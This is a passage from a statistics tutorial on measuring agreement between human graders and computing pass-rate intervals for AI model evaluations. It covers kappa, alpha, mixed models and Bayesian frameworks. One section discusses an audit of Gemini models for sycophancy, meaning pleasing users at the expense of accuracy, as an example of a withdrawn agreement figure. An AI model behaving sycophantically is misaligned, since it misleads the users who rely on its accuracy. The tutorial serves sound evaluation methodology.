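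Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The estimate of 27 is probably too low, because they appear to have based it on the observed spread of the models' average scores, which already includes the raters' disagreement. That spread was no larger than the disagreement alone would produce, so there is no clear sign of a real difference between the models that more raters could detect. Three raters are also too few to show that the models are equally good.

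To include this kind of disagreement in the pass-rate example, suppose each grader also favours or disfavours each model by a separate random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One shared grader then adds $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points to the standard error of the difference, and two shared graders add 3.0. Grading more responses doesn't reduce this error, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about automated graders.

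How many graders a comparison needs depends on how far apart the models are. In the audiology study, the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points whichever of the four raters Li and colleagues removed. For text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings typically became stable only with 100 to 200 raters. An evaluator with only a few graders can at least calculate the difference between the models separately for each one. If the graders disagree about which model is better, a narrow interval from hundreds of shared questions isn't enough to conclude that one is.

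## Measuring agreement between and within graders

When two graders have marked the same responses, an evaluator should first look at each grader's pass rate and how often their grades match. In the crossed version of the example, A passes 66% of the 200 responses and B passes 54%. Their grades match on 82% of the responses, with 102 passed by both and 62 failed by both.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the responses. Two graders who passed responses at random, at A's and B's rates, would both pass $0.66 \times 0.54 = 35.6\%$ and both fail $0.34 \times 0.46 = 15.6\%$. They would agree 51.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the distance from chance agreement, $p_e$, to perfect agreement that the observed agreement, $p_o$, covers:

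$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.513}{1 - 0.513} \approx 0.63.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. According to *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort items into unordered categories. Statisticians have since proposed many alternatives for other designs.

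### Coefficients for different designs

Most of these coefficients have the form $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement (18% for A and B) and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For pass-or-fail grades, the coefficients in the table differ only in $D_e$. Here $p$ is the average pass rate, and $m$ is the number of grades on responses with at least two grades.

| Coefficient | Expected disagreement | Value for A and B | Design |
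| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = 0.487$ | 0.631 | The same two graders mark every response |
| Fleiss' kappa | $2p(1-p) = 0.480$ | 0.625 | Graders rotate, with the same number of grades per response |
| Krippendorff's alpha | $2p(1-p) \times \frac{m}{m-1} = 0.481$ | 0.626 | Some grades are missing, or scores are ordered |
| Gwet's AC1 | $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.520$ | 0.654 | As for Fleiss' kappa, when nearly all responses pass or fail |

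Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders by comparing them in pairs. If two of three graders pass a response, one of the three pairs agrees and two disagree. $D_o$ is the share of disagreeing pairs, averaged over all responses. Kilem Gwet points out in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) that Fleiss extended an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which uses one pooled pass rate for all graders.

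Pooling suits rotating graders because there is no fixed grader A or B. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, calls Cohen's kappa mathematically invalid for rotating graders. The numerical error may be small, as the table suggests, but kappa would depend on which grader's mark the evaluator happened to put in which column.

Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of grades to vary from one response to the next. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers classify 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. One item has only one value, which is excluded because there is no other value to compare it with. Similarly, if graders A and B both grade 40 responses and divide another 160 between them, alpha uses only the 80 grades on the shared responses.

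Alpha can also give partial credit for close scores. In Krippendorff's example, it is 0.743 when every mismatch counts equally, 0.815 when the values are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The evaluator has to choose among these treatments based on what the scores mean, before seeing which gives the highest alpha. For two fixed graders, Cohen's (1968) weighted kappa also gives partial credit for close scores.

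The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as rubric points. In the earlier notation for the variances of response effects, severity and noise, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + s^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Estimating all three variances from A's and B's own grades gives $0.154/0.244 \approx 0.63$. (The 64% given earlier used 0.24 as the total.) This matches Cohen's kappa because, as Tian and colleagues explain, kappa is also an intraclass correlation for randomly chosen raters. Some software reports a "consistency" version of the ICC that leaves out $s^2$. This version is 0.65 for A and B, and it wouldn't fall if B became stricter by a constant amount on a numerical scale. An evaluator who cares about the pass rate needs the version for absolute agreement.

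### How kappa depends on the pass rate

If two graders have the same pass rate and disagree on 8% of responses, their kappa depends heavily on that rate.

| Pass rate | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 92% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 92% | 82% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 | 0.91 |

With 200 responses and a 50% pass rate, the graders both pass 92, both fail 92 and disagree on 16. With a 95% pass rate, they both pass 182, both fail 2 and disagree on 16. Of the 18 responses that at least one grader fails at the 95% pass rate, both graders fail only 2.

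Kappa can even be negative when agreement is very high. In Gwet's example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, rater A alone finds it in 5, rater B alone finds it in 2, and they never agree that it is absent. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is −0.02.

### A flaw in kappa or a useful warning

Gwet regards such results as paradoxes because he would expect graders who agree so often to count as reliable. He argues that if each grader is as accurate on passes as on fails, and their errors are independent, how often they agree depends only on their accuracy. Two graders who are each right 95.8% of the time disagree on 8% of responses, whatever the true pass rate. Their accuracy is the same in every row of the table above, but kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.16.

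The same assumptions also provide the best defence of kappa. For these graders to record a 95% pass rate, the true rate must be about 99.1%, so fewer than two of the 200 responses really fail. Yet each grader fails ten, about eight of them by mistake. Gwet is right that the graders are no less accurate than before, but a kappa as low as 0.16 is appropriate if an evaluator wants to study the failed responses, because most of them would be grading errors.

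Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, had two annotators extract findings from 100 reports and then agree on a consensus. For one finding, superficial siderosis, the annotators scored 98% and 100% in balanced accuracy against the consensus, but their kappa was 0.39. These figures would result if, for example, one annotator recorded the finding in four reports, the other recorded it in only one of those four, and the consensus matched the second annotator. The two would then have agreed on 97% of reports, even though three of the first annotator's four positive findings were wrong.

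Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea of chance. He supposes that a rater either knows the correct category or guesses, and that agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater guessed. A guess produces agreement half the time. To estimate how often someone guesses, he compares the variance of the grades, $p(1-p)$, with its largest possible value of 1/4. The expected chance agreement is therefore

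$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = 2p(1-p).$$

It falls to 9.5% at a pass rate of 95%, which keeps AC1 high.

AC1's weak point is its estimate of how often graders guess. Suppose two graders pass 95% of responses at random without reading any. They will agree 90.5% of the time, and their kappa will be 0, but their AC1 will be about 0.90. When the pass rate is 50%, the formula implies that at least one grader guessed on every response, though half the responses may simply have deserved to pass. Gwet claims that AC1 estimates true reliability well when the trait is very rare or very common, but his derivation assumes that raters who don't guess are always right.

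Simulations have not settled whether AC1 is a better coefficient than Cohen's kappa. Tian and colleagues simulated 562,500 combinations of grader accuracy, pass rate and other settings. The median error of AC1 was −0.009, compared with −0.074 to −0.084 for a group of coefficients that included Cohen's kappa. But they measured error against their own definition of true agreement, which doesn't depend on the pass rate, so a coefficient that does depend on it was likely to do worse. They also report that Grant, Button and Snook endorsed Cohen's kappa after comparing coefficients with raters' ability to tell true cases from false ones.

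Gwet acknowledges in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) that some authors take the paradoxes less seriously than he does. Simon, for instance, argued in 2006 that they aren't a problem in observational data when every category matters equally. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes kappa's popularity partly to a lack of alternatives in statistical software.

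Most evaluators would do better to report agreement on passes and on fails separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended, than to switch coefficients. Agreement on passes is twice the number of responses that both graders passed, divided by the total number of passes they gave. Agreement on fails is calculated the same way. A and B reach $204/240 = 85\%$ on passes and $124/160 = 77.5\%$ on fails. The graders with a 95% pass rate reach 96% on passes but only 20% on fails, which explains their low kappa without any theory of guessing.

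### Why a coefficient is not an error bar

Kappa combines grading noise with differences in severity, which have very different effects on a pass rate, so a low kappa alone doesn't justify widening the binomial interval. If the 36 disagreements between A and B had split evenly, the two graders would have had the same pass rate. If all 36 had been responses that only A passed, A would have passed 36 more responses than B.

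| | Balanced noise | One severe grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pass | 102 | 102 |
| Only A passes | 18 | 36 |
| Only B passes | 18 | 0 |
| Both fail | 62 | 62 |
| Pass rates of A and B | 60% and 60% | 69% and 51% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.625 | 0.637 |
| Standard error of the pass rate (points) | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Fleiss' kappa is identical in the two columns. Cohen's kappa is slightly higher with the severe grader because graders with different pass rates would agree less often by chance. The standard errors are for a split design with two graders and 100 responses each. The first standard error assumes no variation in severity, and the second assumes 12.7 points of variation, which would typically produce an 18-point gap.

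Differences in severity between graders have little effect on kappa because they add little to the observed disagreement. For pass-or-fail grades, the share of responses on which two graders differ equals the variance of the difference between their grades plus the square of the gap between their pass rates. A gap of 18 percentage points adds only $0.18^2 = 0.032$, or 3.2 percentage points, to the disagreement, though severity differences of that size nearly triple the standard error of the pass rate. An evaluator therefore needs each grader's pass rate and a test of the difference, such as McNemar's, in addition to any agreement coefficient.

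### An interval for the coefficient

Because an evaluator calculates agreement from a sample of responses, the coefficient needs an interval of its own. For two graders, Tian and colleagues give a formula by Bloch and Kraemer that fits Fleiss' kappa:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{1-\hat\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\hat\kappa)(1-2\hat\kappa) + \frac{\hat\kappa(2-\hat\kappa)}{2p(1-p)}\right].$$

With $\hat\kappa = 0.625$, $p = 0.6$ and $n = 200$, the variance is 0.0032 and the standard error is 0.056, which gives a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.74. If A and B had shared only 40 responses, the interval would run from 0.38 to 0.87. A high pass rate also widens the interval, because few responses fail. For the graders with a 95% pass rate and a kappa of 0.16, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.40 even with 200 shared responses.

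The bootstrap works for any of the coefficients. The evaluator draws 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each response's grades together, and recalculates the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, from the University of Pennsylvania, provides a bootstrap algorithm for alpha.

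Neither method accounts for the choice of graders. The interval from 0.51 to 0.74 describes how well A and B would agree on other responses, but a different pair might agree much better or worse. Gwet illustrates this with nine psychologists who each classified 40 computer-modified images of adolescents by stage of physical development. Kappa for all nine was 0.62. Leaving out one psychologist raised it to 0.69, and leaving out another lowered it to 0.60. Among the 36 possible panels of seven, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.72. Any two of those panels share at least five members, so two separate panels might differ by more.

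Gwet derived variance formulas that account for the choice of both raters and subjects, but they require every rater to rate every subject. Two graders form only one pair, so no formula can estimate from their data how much agreement varies between pairs. With three or more graders, an evaluator can at least list the agreement for each pair.

### Consistency within one grader

An evaluator can measure within-grader consistency with the same coefficients by treating a grader's first and second marks of the same responses as if they came from two people. Suppose, as before, that A and B change 8% of their grades when they regrade. If the changes go equally in both directions, the pass rate stays at 60% and the disagreement expected by chance is 48%, so kappa is $1 - 0.08/0.48 \approx 0.83$.

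Two graders who had identical standards but were each this inconsistent would also disagree with each other on about 8% of responses. The 18% disagreement between A and B therefore divides roughly into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Each grader's own inconsistency | 8.0% |
| Stable differences of opinion about particular responses | 8.6% |
| The 12-point gap in pass rates, squared | 1.4% |

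A clearer rubric might reduce the differences of opinion. It would do less to reduce inconsistency from fatigue or haste, which the evaluator could address with shorter sessions. The table also shows that even if A and B settled every difference in their standards, their kappa would rise only to about 0.83.

Drift appears only in the direction of the changes, not in the coefficient. With 40 repeated responses, the interval around 0.83 would run from 0.66 to the maximum of 1.

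If the gap between the two grades is very long, the grader's standard may change in the meantime. For the brain-scan study, Mouheb rated translations of 50 reports as good, acceptable or poor, and rated them again eight months later, with a kappa of 0.7. Memory is unlikely to have inflated the kappa after so long, but some of the ratings may have changed because of a new standard rather than carelessness.

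### A kappa that its author withdrew

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, shows how an agreement figure can go wrong. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy. An automated grader scored 8,830 responses, and five people checked it by rating 73 of them, giving 236 ratings in all. An earlier version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three main raters and concluded that people could recognize sycophancy reliably.

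Keough has since withdrawn that figure. He couldn't reproduce it from the released data, and a statistical report released with the data recorded that the calculation had failed. The 0.71 seems to have come from an early draft that used only 18 responses and three raters, chosen after Keough excluded a fourth "who agreed with no one".

Either problem alone would have made the figure unreliable. For two raters with a kappa of 0.71 on 18 responses and an even split of verdicts, the interval would run from about 0.38 to 1. A third rater would narrow it only somewhat. Dropping a dissenter also necessarily raises agreement, as removing one psychologist did in Gwet's example. The excluded rater may have misunderstood the task, or may have been the only one applying a standard that many other people share.

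The replacement figures are lower. For whether a response was sycophantic at all, the average kappa between pairs of raters is 0.58. This average leaves out one pair because one rater gave the same label to all 18 responses they shared. Keough treats kappa as undefined for that pair and reports that counting it as zero lowers the average to 0.52. Whether the exclusion is fair depends on the other rater's labels. By Cohen's formula, kappa is zero if that rater used both labels. It is undefined only if both raters gave every response the same label, in which case they agreed completely.

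The average kappa is only 0.21 on the five-point scale for how sycophantic a response was. If this kappa is unweighted, it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as full disagreement, and a weighted kappa would probably be higher.

The raters weren't independent of the study either. Keough was one of the five, and three of the five were members of his family. They didn't know which model had written a response, but they knew the study's hypotheses, and shared expectations could have made them agree more than strangers would. But Keough had favoured responses on which the automated grader's repeated votes differed, and people may agree less about those than about typical responses. He now presents the human ratings as a consistency check, not as independent evidence.

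The automated grader's agreement with the human consensus looks better, with a kappa of 0.78 and matching verdicts on 70 of the 73 responses, but the kappa is uncertain because the human raters judged only nine responses sycophantic. The automated grader missed three of those nine. Kappa would have been 0.69 if it had missed one more and 0.86 if it had missed one fewer. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.42 to 1. Despite the agreement on verdicts, the automated grader's finer sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with the human averages, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

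### What the usual cut-offs rest on

Keough's paper labels the 0.78 "substantial agreement", which matches a scale by Landis and Koch. On that scale, as Caban reports it, a kappa above 0.21 is fair, above 0.41 moderate and above 0.61 substantial. Caban says that the scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation, an objection he aims mainly at automated graders. For human graders, a more serious problem is that the bands ignore the pass rate. The graders who disagreed on 8% of responses would have a kappa of 0.75 at an 80% pass rate, which is substantial, but their kappa would be below fair at a 95% pass rate.

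The same words mean different things on other scales. Mouheb and colleagues used McHugh's scale and counted a variable as reliable if agreement was at least moderate. Fifteen of their 17 categorical variables qualified. The two lowest kappas were 0.39 and 0.59, so 0.59 evidently fell below moderate on McHugh's scale, though it would be moderate on Landis and Koch's.

Krippendorff's cut-off concerns whether a researcher can rely on the data. Caban cites Krippendorff's textbook for a minimum alpha of 0.67 in exploratory work, and proposes 0.70 for scoring safety, bias or risk and 0.80 where deployment or compliance depends on the score. Basing the threshold on the consequences of an error is more sensible than describing values with adjectives. The particular values are still conventions, and Krippendorff's own guide to computing alpha gives no minimum, only an ideal of 1.

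These labels are inconclusive for A and B. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.63 counts as "substantial", but their alpha of 0.626 is below 0.67, and the intervals around both figures include values on either side of each cutoff. Even an alpha of 0.80 wouldn't guarantee a dependable pass rate. At a 60% pass rate, two graders could reach that alpha while disagreeing on 19 of 200 responses. If the same grader were the lenient one every time, their pass rates would differ by 9.5 points.

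An evaluator can set a more useful requirement by basing it on how the grades will be used. If developers will study individual failures, the evaluator could require graders to agree on, say, 80% of fails. A and B fall just short of that, at 77.5%. If the grades will only produce a pass rate, the evaluator could instead limit how much uncertainty the graders' severity may add to that rate.

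## Computing an interval that includes the graders

An evaluator can treat A and B as fixed graders if the pass rate describes only their judgement, or as random graders if they stand in for a wider pool. In the crossed version of the example, the standard error of the 60% pass rate is about 3.1 points with fixed graders and 6.6 points with random graders.

Evaluators seldom draw graders at random, which weakens the case for treating them as random. They hire colleagues, contractors or whoever answers an advertisement. The random-grader interval is still usually closer to what readers need, but it tends to be too narrow if the evaluator recruited people who think alike.

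### The two standard errors, step by step

For fixed graders, the evaluator gives each response the average of its two grades. In the crossed version, 102 responses score 1, 36 score one half and 62 score 0. The mean is 0.6 and the average square is $(102 + 36 \times 0.25)/200 = 0.555$, so the variance is $0.555 - 0.6^2 = 0.195$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.195}{200}} \approx 0.031,$$

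or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 66%. It is slightly narrower than the binomial interval because averaging two grades removes some of the noise.

For random graders, the evaluator also has to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of severity. The pass rates of A and B are each 6 points from their mean of 60, so their variance is $(6^2 + 6^2)/(2-1) = 72$ squared percentage points. Some of this is grading noise, since even two equally severe graders would rarely have identical pass rates. The standard error of the gap between A and B was 2.9 points, so the gap has a variance of about 8.3, half of which (4.1) comes from each grader. Subtracting 4.1 from 72 leaves 68, so the estimate of $s$ is $\sqrt{68}$, or 8.2 points, which is close to the 8 points assumed in the earlier examples.

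Averaging two graders halves the severity variance, so the full standard error is

$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + \frac{68}{2}} \approx 6.6 \text{ points}.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 would give an interval from 47% to 73%.

The same calculation works for the split version, but A and B marked different responses, so more of their 12-point gap may be due to chance. The standard error of the gap is 6.9 points, and the estimate of $s$ falls to about 7.

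The choice between fixed and random graders can matter far more than this. In Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study, the three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, for an overall average of 3.51. For these particular raters, the standard error calculated from the published sums of squares is about 0.03, which gives an interval from 3.4 to 3.6. For raters in general, the standard error calculated from the three averages is 0.44. With the larger multiplier that three raters require, the interval runs from 1.6 to 5.4, which covers most of the scale even though the study collected 6,960 ratings.

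In their comparison of the AI models, the p-value was below $10^{-16}$ with fixed raters and 0.76 with random ones.

### Why two graders can't show how large severity is

McNemar's test gave strong evidence that A and B differ in severity, but it didn't measure how much graders in the pool typically differ. The estimate of 8.2 points comes from a single gap between two graders. If severity follows a normal distribution, a 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 3 points to beyond 49, the largest value possible at a pass rate of 60%, so its upper end isn't useful.

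The multiplier of 1.96 applies when the evaluator knows the standard error. When the evaluator estimates the standard error from few observations, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution and is larger. Its size depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate. The multiplier is 12.7 with one degree of freedom and 4.3 with two.

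Two graders provide only one difference in severity, so the estimate of how much severity varies has one degree of freedom. The crossed standard error also includes variation from sampling responses, which is well estimated from 200 responses, and Satterthwaite's approximation gives the total about 1.5 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then about 6, and the interval runs from 19% to 101%. The multiplier for two degrees of freedom, 4.3, would still give 32% to 88%, and the multiplier for one, 12.7, would extend the interval below zero and above 100%.

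Two graders can also be too few to reveal the problem. If $s$ is really 8 points, then in about one crossed study in five, the two graders would have such similar pass rates that subtracting the noise would give an estimate of zero for $s$. In a split study, this would happen about two times in five. The evaluator would then report an interval close to the binomial one and have no reason to doubt it.

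### More graders, earlier data or a range of assumptions

The most direct remedy is to hire more graders. The table shows the effect of dividing the 200 responses among them, again with $s$ at 8 points.

| Graders | Standard error (points) | t multiplier | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 84 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 25 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 10 |
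| 20 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 8 |

Adding a third grader narrows the interval mostly by improving the estimate of how much graders vary in severity, and only slightly by averaging over more graders. Beyond about eight graders, the multiplier is close enough to 1.96 that the difference hardly matters.

The estimate can instead come from an earlier study. Suppose a previous evaluation with the same rubric used 11 graders and found a severity of 8 points. For the crossed version, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the multiplier about 2.1, so the interval would run from 46% to 74%. The earlier graders should come from the same kind of pool as the current ones, and the two pass rates should be similar, since $s$ shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100%.

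*FLUID* (2026), an evaluation of AI guidance for practical tasks, used separate calibration ratings to estimate how strict each of three raters was and how tolerant each was about the timing of the guidance, then adjusted the main ratings accordingly. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.993 with the raw averages, so the adjustment changed little. The researchers still call it exploratory because they had few raters and few calibration events. Such an adjustment can correct for differences among three raters, but it can't show whether their average matches that of the wider pool of raters.

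An evaluator without earlier data can compute the interval for several values of $s$ and report them all. The crossed version, with the ordinary multiplier of 1.96, gives the following range.

| Assumed severity (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1 | 54% to 66% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 53% to 67% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 51% to 69% |
| 8 | 6.5 | 47% to 73% |
| 15 | 11.1 | 38% to 82% |

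The value of 3 points matches the spread in the Linux instructors' pass rates for whole students, and the values of 5 and 15 match the average and high correlations among telephone interviewers. The evaluator can also start from a conclusion and work out how small $s$ must be to support it. The claim that the model passes more than half the time is supported only if $s$ is below about 5.7 points. A reader who knows the field can judge whether such a small $s$ is plausible more easily than they can judge an interval that runs from 19% to 101%.

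### Resampling graders and responses

Instead of using a formula, an evaluator can imitate repetitions of the study by resampling the data. Pandita and colleagues give a procedure for crossed grading, which for A and B works as follows:

1. Draw 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. Draw two graders at random from A and B, also allowing repeats.
3. Build a new table from the grades that those graders gave to those responses, and calculate its pass rate.
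4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the pass rates.

Skipping the second step gives the fixed-grader interval. For split grading, the evaluator first draws a grader, then draws from the responses assigned to that grader. Pandita and colleagues use a similar procedure for comments that people rated in batches, but warn that designs with sparse or overlapping assignments may need a different one.

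Resampling only two graders makes the interval too narrow. A and B each appear once in half of the samples, A appears twice in a quarter, and B appears twice in the remaining quarter. No sample can contain a grader more lenient than A or stricter than B, although the pool surely contains some. The resulting standard error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 from the formula, and the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

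On average, resampling $G$ graders leaves out $1/G$ of the variance they cause, which is half with two graders, a fifth with five and a twentieth with 20. Pandita and colleagues similarly say that resampling from a finite pool is an imperfect substitute for collecting more ratings. They reran their analysis with only five of the 123 raters in their conversation-safety data. They report that the p-values came to resemble those from the toxicity data, which also had few raters, but they didn't test whether an interval based on five raters is wide enough.

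### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error groups the grades by grader and makes no assumption about how grades within a group are related. Miller recommends this method for related test questions, such as those about the same passage, and here each group is a grader instead of a passage. The evaluator subtracts the overall pass rate from every grade, adds up the differences for each grader, and squares each sum. The standard error is the square root of the total of these squares, divided by the number of grades.

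In the split version, A passed 66 responses when 60% of 100 would be 60, so A's sum is +6, and B's is −6. The calculation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2 + (-6)^2}{200^2}} \approx 0.042.$$

This estimate of 4.2 points is too low, for the same reason as in resampling. Multiplying the variance by $G/(G-1)$, which is 2 here, raises the estimate to 6.0 points. The evaluator should then use a t multiplier with $G - 1$ degrees of freedom, which is again 12.7.

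In crossed grading, grades of the same response are related too. The evaluator calculates one variance with the grades grouped by grader and another with them grouped by response, then adds the two. Both include the variance from treating all 400 grades as independent, so the evaluator subtracts it once. The standard error is 4.7 points without the correction for having only two graders and 6.3 with it. Software differs in which corrections it applies by default, so an evaluator with few graders should check the settings. The method is quick and works well with 20 or more graders who have similar workloads. With two or three, its main advantage is that the large multiplier makes the lack of information obvious.

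### Mixed logistic models

A mixed logistic model adds up the effects of the response and the grader on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta + a_i + b_j.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that grader $j$ passes response $i$. The response effects $a_i$ and the severities $b_j$ each come from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width the software estimates. The model is called mixed because it combines a fixed quantity, $\beta$, with random ones. It can handle unequal workloads, missing grades and partly overlapping assignments, and an evaluator can add terms for the subject area or the grading session. When each response has only one grade, the evaluator has to leave out $a_i$, because the data can't separate it from chance.

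$\beta$ describes a typical response marked by a typical grader, so converting it to a percentage does not give the average pass rate over all responses. In the crossed version, where most responses are either clear passes or clear fails, $\beta$ would convert to more than 70%, even though the average pass rate is 60%. To get the pass rate, the evaluator has to average the predicted probabilities over the distributions of $a_i$ and $b_j$, and do the same for the ends of the interval.

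With few graders, the estimate of how much $b_j$ varies is again unreliable. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, has the same downward bias as the uncorrected cluster calculation. In the percentage-point version of the problem, it would estimate the variation in severity between A and B at 5.6 points instead of 8.2. The estimate can also be zero, in which case the software reports an interval that ignores differences in severity.

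### How often an analysis without graders goes wrong

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters*, simulated the effect of leaving the rater term out of an analysis. They wanted to know whether a short questionnaire for delirium could replace a longer one. In each simulated study, 30 raters assessed 100 patients at five time points. At each point, one rater used one method and a different rater used the other, and each recorded yes or no.

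Wang and colleagues first gave the two methods the same true effect, so that any significant difference was a false positive. At a significance level of 0.05, about 5% of studies should produce one. Over 1,000 simulated studies, the rate was 0.056 with a model that included rater effects, and 0.270 with the same model without them. (They used a probit model, which replaces the log-odds with a scale based on the normal distribution.)

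This result is for a comparison of two methods, not a single pass rate. The simulation also drew each rater's severity separately for the two methods, so a rater could be lenient with one and strict with the other, and severity didn't cancel out in the comparison. The severities were fairly large, roughly 12 and 16 percentage points when converted from the probit scale, but each rater made only about 17 assessments per method.

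The result is similar in the running example, which has less severity and more responses per grader. With two graders, 100 responses each and a severity of 8 points, the true standard error is 6.6 points, while the binomial standard error is 3.5. A 95% binomial interval would miss the pool's pass rate about 30% of the time.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* describes a similar simulation based on real ratings of summaries. The researchers fitted a mixed model in which annotators differ in severity and in which systems they prefer, then changed the model so that all the systems were equally good and used it to generate new ratings. Each simulated study had 100 documents, three judgements per summary, and between 3 and 300 annotators in total. Standard tests that ignored the annotators produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have, and the problem was worse with few annotators.

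An analysis that includes rater effects can still be inconclusive if the study is small. Wang and colleagues' real data consisted of 42 pairs of readings from 20 patients and six raters. The difference between the questionnaires had a p-value of 0.523, and they concluded that the two may be interchangeable. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 2.4 on the probit scale. A shift of 2.4 would raise a 50% chance of a positive result to 99%, so the data couldn't rule out a very large difference.

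The theory behind their method also assumes many raters. They say the method still works with a few if the raters agree reasonably well, but that condition is hard to check with only a few raters.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian model can use the same equation for the grades, with a prior for every unknown quantity. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the grades gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible after seeing the data. Software draws thousands of samples from the posterior. For each sample, the evaluator calculates the pass rate averaged over responses and over new graders from the pool. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. If the evaluator used the estimated severities of A and B instead of new graders, the interval would apply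 only to those two people.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework of this kind for graders. It is designed mainly to check automated graders against people, but it also estimates how well the evaluated models perform. Each grader has a severity of their own, drawn from one distribution for humans and another for automated graders. Because graders of the same type share a distribution, the framework pulls the severity estimate for a grader with few grades towards that type's average. The paper's examples use scores from 1 to 10, but *LLM judges on trial*, the institute's plain-language account, lists pass-or-fail grades among the outcomes the framework can handle.

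Dubois and colleagues also use the model to show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When they removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated the scores again, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity.

They tested the framework only on simulated data. The hierarchical example has three human graders and three automated ones. The hierarchical model fitted about as well as a simpler one, which they expected because they hadn't simulated a hierarchy. The examples show how to fit and read the models, but not how often an interval based on three people would contain the pass rate of the wider pool of graders.

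The institute's more general framework has been tested on real evaluation results, but not on human grades. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applied it to results from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, with 257 to 3,498 questions each. The paper also applied it to four models on GAIA, a test of AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Its statistical models group results by benchmark and subject area, and an evaluator would have to group them by grader instead.

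In one of their results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% on 1,257 coding questions. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most were reasoning questions, but the hierarchical estimate lay midway between the two scores. The same problem arises when graders have unequal workloads. If A had marked 150 responses and B 50, at the same pass rates as before, the overall pass rate would be 63%, and a hierarchical model would move the estimate back towards 60%.

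Their rule for declaring two models equivalent works poorly for intervals that include the graders. They treat performance as equivalent if the narrower of two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With few graders, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other, and applying the rule would then mean treating a lack of information as evidence of equality.

Accounts also differ on what the framework changed in practice. *HiBayES*, a summary on the AI Security Institute's website, describes a comparison of two models in which conventional tests found significant differences and the new method found no meaningful ones. Luettgau and colleagues' paper reports similar differences under both methods, with intervals that don't overlap on either benchmark.

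Luettgau and colleagues present hierarchical models as reliable even with fewer than 20 data points. With only two graders, that reliability depends on the prior for how much severity varies, because the data contain so little information about it. The two frameworks use very different priors for the spread between groups. The prior in Dubois and colleagues has a median of 1 on the log-odds scale. If the average grader passes 60% of responses, a grader that far from average would pass about 80% if lenient or 35% if strict. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use a half-normal prior (the right half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1, which is about 2.4 percentage points at the same pass rate. They chose it for benchmarks, where thousands of answers could outweigh the prior.

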